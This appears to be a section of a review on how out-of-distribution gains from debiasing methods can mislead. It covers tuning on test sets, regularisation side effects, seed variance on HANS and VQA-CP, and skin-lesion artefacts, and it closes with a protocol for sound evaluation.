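DBR is clearly better than reweighting on MNLI and HANS. Both methods gain the same amount on HANS, but reweighting loses 3 points on MNLI and DBR loses none, so the gain didn't require that loss. The choice is less clear on the Quora data, where reweighting loses 5.8 points on familiar questions but gains almost three times as much as DBR on PAWS.

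The same method's reported gains can also differ widely between papers. Confidence regularisation gains 18.9 points on PAWS in one paper and 9.5 in the other, with the same base model. Li and colleagues took some of their comparison figures from earlier work, so tuning or random seeds may explain part of the difference.

The large gains on PAWS also start from a very low score. InterpoLL raises BERT from 33.8% to 56.9%, and random guessing would get about 50%. Without separate scores for duplicates and non-duplicates, we can't tell whether BERT learned to compare the questions or just answered "duplicate" less often. The biggest model Korakakis and colleagues tried, T5-3B, improved from 51.2% to 65.1%.

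Korakakis and colleagues found much smaller gains when they ran four of the methods on GLUE-X, a collection of OOD tests that doesn't target a particular cue. Three earlier methods had gained between 10 and 12 points on average on the challenge sets for MNLI, FEVER and Quora, but they gained 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 points on GLUE-X. InterpoLL's average gain fell from 16.4 points to 3.1. Either most of the improvement applies only to the cues in the challenge sets, or those cues matter little in GLUE-X.

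The results on abusive tweets show how comparing methods can help judge a large loss in average accuracy. Product of experts raised accuracy on the minority groups from 35.6% to 53.1% but lowered average accuracy from 81.3% to 69.5%. InterpoLL reached 61.2% on the minority groups and lowered average accuracy by only 2.5 points, to 78.8%. Most of the 12 points that product of experts lost were therefore not necessary for improving accuracy on those groups.

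Larger models can show the same trade-off. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answer questions about images, on sets with a growing share of examples with misleading cues. Accuracy rose on new examples with misleading cues and fell on examples without them. The paper suggests that the models had used shortcuts to do well on the examples without misleading cues. Losing those shortcuts would be expected to lower accuracy there, but accuracy would change in the same way on both kinds of examples if the models had learned to distrust the obvious answer.

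Many papers emphasise an OOD gain or an average, but even a large OOD gain doesn't show how performance on familiar data changed. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) raises the mean accuracy of a model that judges answers about images from 68.1% to 78.5% over six OOD tests. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports gains over ordinary training of 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA, both measured on the shifted data.

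*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) improves the average on PACS by 2.1 points. Ordinary training averages 62.2%, with 93.2% on photographs, 66.0% on paintings, 51.8% on cartoons and 37.6% on sketches. Among the sketches, OODSelect could find a clearly negative correlation for only 6% of the images. A higher score on sketches may mean that a model recognises drawings better, and be only weak evidence that it has stopped using a shortcut.

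## When is an out-of-distribution gain misleading?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score can rise even if the model uses the intended feature no more than before. The researchers may have tuned the model on the OOD test set, almost any disturbance of training might have produced the same gain, or they may have had a lucky run. A model can also stop using a known cue without replacing it with anything better. Most of the evidence comes from BERT, ResNet image classifiers, and visual question answering models of 2020 or earlier, though a few studies from 2025 and 2026 use newer language models.

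### Exploiting the design of the test

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it, and usually picks from a list of more than 1,000 answers. The wording of the question is a strong cue. For example, most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes". VQA-CP, a rearranged version of the dataset VQA v2, tests reliance on this cue. To build it, researchers sorted the questions into 65 types by their first words, grouped them by type and answer, and assigned each group at random to the training or test set. So an answer that is common for a question type in training tends to be rare for that type in the test set.

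Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that the answer frequencies in the training and test sets are roughly inverses of each other. Suppose the answer to 90% of the training questions of one type is "yes" and the answer to 90% of the test questions of that type is "no". A program that inverts the training frequencies and draws its answers at random from the result will answer "no" 90% of the time. It will get 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of those test questions right without looking at the images. They wrote such a program, and it got 83% of the yes/no questions right, while the best published method in their comparison got 73%.

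They also tried two simple changes to an ordinary model. The first rules out the model's highest-scoring answer at test time. The second, a random-image penalty, pairs each training question with a random image and penalises the model for giving the correct answer a high score. The table compares both changes with a version of Clark and colleagues' learned mixin, which had the best published overall score.

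| Accuracy (%) | Test: yes/no | Test: number | Test: other | Test: all | Held-out training questions: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses, inverted | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary training | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 |
| Favourite answer ruled out | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 |
| Random-image penalty | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 |
| Learned mixin | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 | 52.0 | – |

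The random-image penalty beats every published method overall, but its gain over ordinary training comes almost entirely from yes/no and number questions. On the other questions, where inverted guessing doesn't help, it gains 0.2 points. It also loses more than 10 points on questions held out from the training set.

Researchers usually checked performance on familiar data by retraining their method on VQA v2 and testing it there, which would have missed most of that loss. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that lead to different answers, so its answers are more balanced and a method has less of a skew to invert. After retraining on VQA v2, the random-image penalty lowered the score by only 2.7 points. Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend holding out 8,000 VQA-CP training questions and testing the same trained model on both those questions and the VQA-CP test set. They call this an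 example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

Designers of methods for HANS can also use knowledge of the test. Clark and colleagues gave their bias-only model features such as whether the premise contains all the hypothesis's words and whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, which are nearly the definitions of two kinds of HANS pairs. These features make sense if the aim is to remove that one cue, but the resulting score is poor evidence of how the method handles cues that nobody has specified. However, half of the HANS pairs are entailed, so a model that simply inverts the cue scores only 50%.

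### Choosing the model on the test set

VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers used its test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, show how much this can matter. They trained image classifiers on data without counterexamples and saved the model repeatedly during training. They then chose one saved version by its accuracy on in-distribution validation data and another by its accuracy on the counterexamples in the test set.

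The table gives results for pictures of dogs and cats, where the cue is fur brightness. LfF reweights the training examples, SelecMix blends pairs of images, and BiasEdit, which Seo and colleagues developed, creates counterexamples with an image editor.

| Accuracy (%) | Chosen on ID data: counterexamples | Chosen on ID data: cue-aligned | Chosen on test: counterexamples | Chosen on test: cue-aligned |
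|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.0 | 97.3 | 25.8 | 93.5 |
| LfF | 30.4 | 83.5 | 54.4 | 59.8 |
| SelecMix | 32.4 | 72.3 | 81.0 | 29.0 |
| BiasEdit | 59.0 | 96.9 | 69.0 | 94.4 |

If Seo and colleagues had reported only the best counterexample score, SelecMix would seem to gain 55 points over ordinary training. It gains 12 points when the version is chosen using in-distribution data. The version that scores 81% on counterexamples gets only 29% of the cue-aligned pictures right, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it mostly predicts the opposite of what the cue indicates.

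Ordinary training can also score higher on a test set when that test set is used to choose the epoch. *BiasBed* (2022) reports the accuracy of ordinary training on pictures reduced to their edges, averaged over ten runs. Accuracy was 32.6% with the epoch that scored best on this test, but 22.6% with the epoch that scored best on validation data. A new method could therefore appear to gain ten points only because its epoch was chosen on the test set and the baseline's on validation data.

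In-distribution validation can't reliably identify the most robust model, but it uses only information that would be available in practice. Tuning a method against one cue and testing it on others can reveal overtuning. *Think Twice* (2023) did this with two debiasing methods for question answering, and both did best on the cue used for tuning, often by a large margin.

### Gains from regularisation

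Regularisation reduces how closely a model fits its training data. Almost any form of it might help on VQA-CP, because it makes the model less likely to give answers that are common in training but rare in the test set.

The methods HINT and SCR seemed to work for a better reason. They train a model to depend on the parts of an image that people consider relevant to the question. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this explanation by giving the methods useless information. In one version, they inverted the human relevance scores, so the model learned to depend on irrelevant regions. In two others, they used random scores, which were fixed in one and changed every epoch in the other. The table shows accuracy on the VQA-CP test set, averaged over five runs. The model without either method scored 40.1%.

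| Regions the model learns to depend on | HINT (%) | SCR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the regions and added a penalty that pushes the score of every answer, including the correct one, towards zero. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training questions gave an accuracy of 48.9%.

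A short calculation shows how little this penalty teaches. Suppose an answer is correct in a share p of cases that look the same to the model. With the penalty on all questions, the expected loss for a score s is

$$-p\log s-(1-p)\log(1-s)-\log(1-s),$$

which is smallest at s = p/2. Without the last term, it is smallest at s = p. In theory, then, the penalty halves the score of every answer and leaves their order unchanged. Yet in practice it raised accuracy to 48.2%, so the gain must come from how the penalty disrupts training.

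All these methods lowered accuracy on the training data, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 78.0%. Shrestha and colleagues take this as a sign that the models aren't using the images properly, because a model that used them properly should do well on both the training and test data. But giving up a useful cue also lowers accuracy on familiar data, so the drop alone is weak evidence, and the results with random regions are more convincing.

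The human information made the models rely slightly more on the relevant regions, but this did not produce the gain in accuracy. The region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant ones in 29.8% of cases with HINT and 19.8% with SCR. Both figures were higher than with irrelevant or random regions.

Debiasing methods for language can benefit from regularisation as well. Utama and colleagues got part of their gain on HANS from self-distillation alone.

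### Lucky runs

Training the same model twice on the same data can produce very different out-of-distribution scores. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on the MNLI development set was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. The table shows accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs.

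| Kind of overlap | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

On pairs that swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

With a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 17. If researchers train n models with each of two methods, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

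$$12\sqrt{2/n}.$$

The standard error of the difference between two methods' average scores is 7.6 points with five runs of each method and 5.4 with ten. Reducing it to 2.5 points, so that a 5-point gain would stand out from chance, takes about 46 runs of each method.

Random variation between training runs also makes tuning on the test set more harmful. Suppose researchers try five equally good settings, train one model with each, and report the best score on lexical overlap. If the scores are roughly normally distributed around 28%, the best of five will average about 42%, so the researchers would report a gain of about 14 points on average, even though the settings made no difference.

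The overall HANS score varies less than the score on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, because those pairs make up only a sixth of the test. A standard deviation of 12 points on them amounts to only 2 points on the overall score. Product of experts gained about eight points overall over ordinary training, and Utama and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.6 points for it, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain.

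Debiasing itself may make scores less stable. Clark and colleagues saw large differences between runs on HANS and suspected that combining two models made them larger. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), product of experts reached 74.6% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points over six runs.

These differences are more than measurement error. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the successful and unsuccessful runs of BERT lie in separate basins of the loss surface, meaning that training settled on different solutions. A lucky run can therefore produce a model that is really better at using word order, but it would be a mistake to credit the training method for the improvement.

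The same problem appears in newer work. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing the initial weights or the order of the data left in-distribution accuracy unchanged but often changed out-of-distribution accuracy by at least 10 points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90.

Repeating only the fine-tuning can also miss variation that comes from pretraining. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares copies of the language model Pythia that differ only in their pretraining random seed. After the same fine-tuning, their accuracy on questions that require combining two separately learned facts ranged from 21% to 32% for the 160-million-parameter model and from 30% to 54% for the 410-million-parameter one.

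### Ignoring the artefact without learning the disease

A model may stop using the known cues and still do no better on data from other sources. *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) studied this with classifiers that distinguish melanoma from benign skin lesions. Lesion photographs often contain artefacts such as rulers, hair, ink markings and dark corners, some of which are more common with one diagnosis than the other.

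Bissoto and colleagues used *trap sets*, which split a dataset so that the correlation between artefacts and diagnosis in the training set is reversed in the test set. They could set the strength of the trap from 0, a random split, to 1. At full strength, the correlation between rulers and melanoma was 0.35 in the training set and −0.34 in the test set. The method needs labels for the artefacts but not a second dataset.

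They divided the training images into more than 90 groups by diagnosis and combination of artefacts, then trained ResNet-50 with group DRO. They also tried *NoiseCrop*, which replaces everything around the lesion in the test images with random noise and enlarges the lesion to fill the frame. The scores are AUC values on the full-strength trap test.

| Training | Original test images | With NoiseCrop |
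|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.58 | Above 0.72 |
| Group DRO | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The ordinary model had evidently learned something useful about lesions but didn't rely on it when the artefacts were visible. With NoiseCrop, group DRO added no more than 0.02. Group DRO reached 0.77 when Bissoto and colleagues tuned it with information from the test, but they present this only as an upper bound.

They then tested the models on four other sets of skin images. Group DRO helped on PH2, which has dark corners like those in the training data. In the Derm7pt collection, it helped on ordinary camera images only after heavily biased training, and it didn't help at all on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Derm7pt has few dark corners, and its rulers look different from those in the training data. Adding NoiseCrop gave a consistent advantage only on PAD-UFES-20,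 which has ink markings like those in the training data, and lowered the scores on the other three sets.

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the models learned to ignore familiar artefacts instead of relying on medically relevant features. This explanation fits the pattern of results, but they proposed it after seeing them, and four small datasets that differ in many other ways can't confirm it. A more direct test would add unfamiliar artefacts to the same images and compare the scores.

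Language models are similarly inconsistent across tests. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models of up to 32 billion parameters on SNLI or MNLI and tested them on seven other language-inference datasets throughout training. For each dataset, they subtracted the out-of-distribution score predicted from in-distribution accuracy, then checked whether the remainders for different datasets rose and fell together. For the same pair of datasets, the correlation could be positive in one model and negative in another, and bigger models were no more consistent. The 30-billion-parameter OPT trained on SNLI scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gets 50%.

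These models had at most 128 training examples, so their scores were noisy and the results may not hold for models trained on a full dataset. But the choice of test also matters for debiasing methods. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another.

### What a challenge-set gain does show

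A gain on a challenge set is still evidence about the cue that the set targets. If accuracy rises on counterexamples and does not fall on cue-aligned examples, the model follows the cue less often. This can be useful even if the model still relies on other cues. For example, a hospital that knows its images contain rulers would want a classifier that ignores them.

For a task with two labels and equally many examples of each kind, the share of predictions that agree with the cue is

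$$\frac{A+(1-C)}{2},$$

where A is the accuracy on cue-aligned examples and C the accuracy on counterexamples. The table applies this to the dog and cat classifiers that Seo and colleagues chose on ID data.

| Method | Agreement with the cue (%) | Average accuracy of the two groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89 | 58.7 |
| SelecMix | 70 | 52.3 |
| BiasEdit | 69 | 78.0 |

SelecMix and BiasEdit reduced agreement with the cue by almost the same amount, but only BiasEdit improved average accuracy at distinguishing dogs from cats. BiasEdit's gain doesn't depend on having more images. When Seo and colleagues trained on a random sample of the edited dataset, no larger than the original one, average accuracy was still 73.1%.

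A higher HANS score can also reflect both a real improvement and a shift in how often the model gives each answer. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs from 17.8% to 53.5% but lowered it on entailed ones from 99.4% to 85.6%. BERT answered "entailment" less often, but the gain was much larger than the loss, so overall accuracy on these pairs rose by about 11 points.

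Some researchers guard against several of these errors. Bissoto and colleagues tuned their main models on a random part of the training data, trained each one ten times, and labelled the results that used test information. Mendelson and Belinkov implemented all the debiasing methods they compared in the same codebase, trained each model with five seeds, and tuned new settings on ID accuracy. But for familiar settings they used values known to work well, which earlier researchers may have chosen using a challenge set.

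### A protocol for testing a debiasing method

1. Choose every setting without OOD labels, including when to stop training, or state which labels the choice used. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists for each method whether it needed cue labels for training, validation or neither. If the validation data do have such labels, *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) recommends choosing by the harmonic mean, 2AC/(A + C), which penalises a low score in either group. For SelecMix on dogs and cats, the ordinary average favours the model with the reversed cue, by 55.0 to 52.3, while the harmonic mean favours the other one, by 44.7 to 42.7. With many groups, *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) suggests using the average of the three worst groups, because choosing by the single worst one is less reliable.

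2. Train the baseline and the new method with the same number of seeds, and tune both with the same care. Publish the score of every run as well as the mean and standard deviation. Five runs may be enough for a large gain in overall HANS accuracy, but not for a gain of a few points on the lexical overlap pairs.

3. Include controls that keep everything about the method except its information about the cue. If the method deletes examples, delete the same number at random. If it uses product of experts, shuffle the bias-only model's predictions among training examples with the same label. The predictions then have the same range of confidence but no longer identify the cue-aligned examples. Whatever gain remains doesn't come from knowing the cue.

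4. Report accuracy separately for cue-aligned examples, counterexamples and each label, and take the ID and OOD scores from the same trained models. Retraining on a more balanced dataset for the ID score can hide the damage, as it did with VQA-CP.

5. Test at least one cue that the method does not target, and choose it before tuning. A method aimed at word overlap in MNLI, for example, should also face pairs in which a negated hypothesis is not a contradiction. If accuracy on those pairs falls while the HANS score rises, the model has probably switched to a second cue. If it stays the same, the gain may be limited to word overlap.
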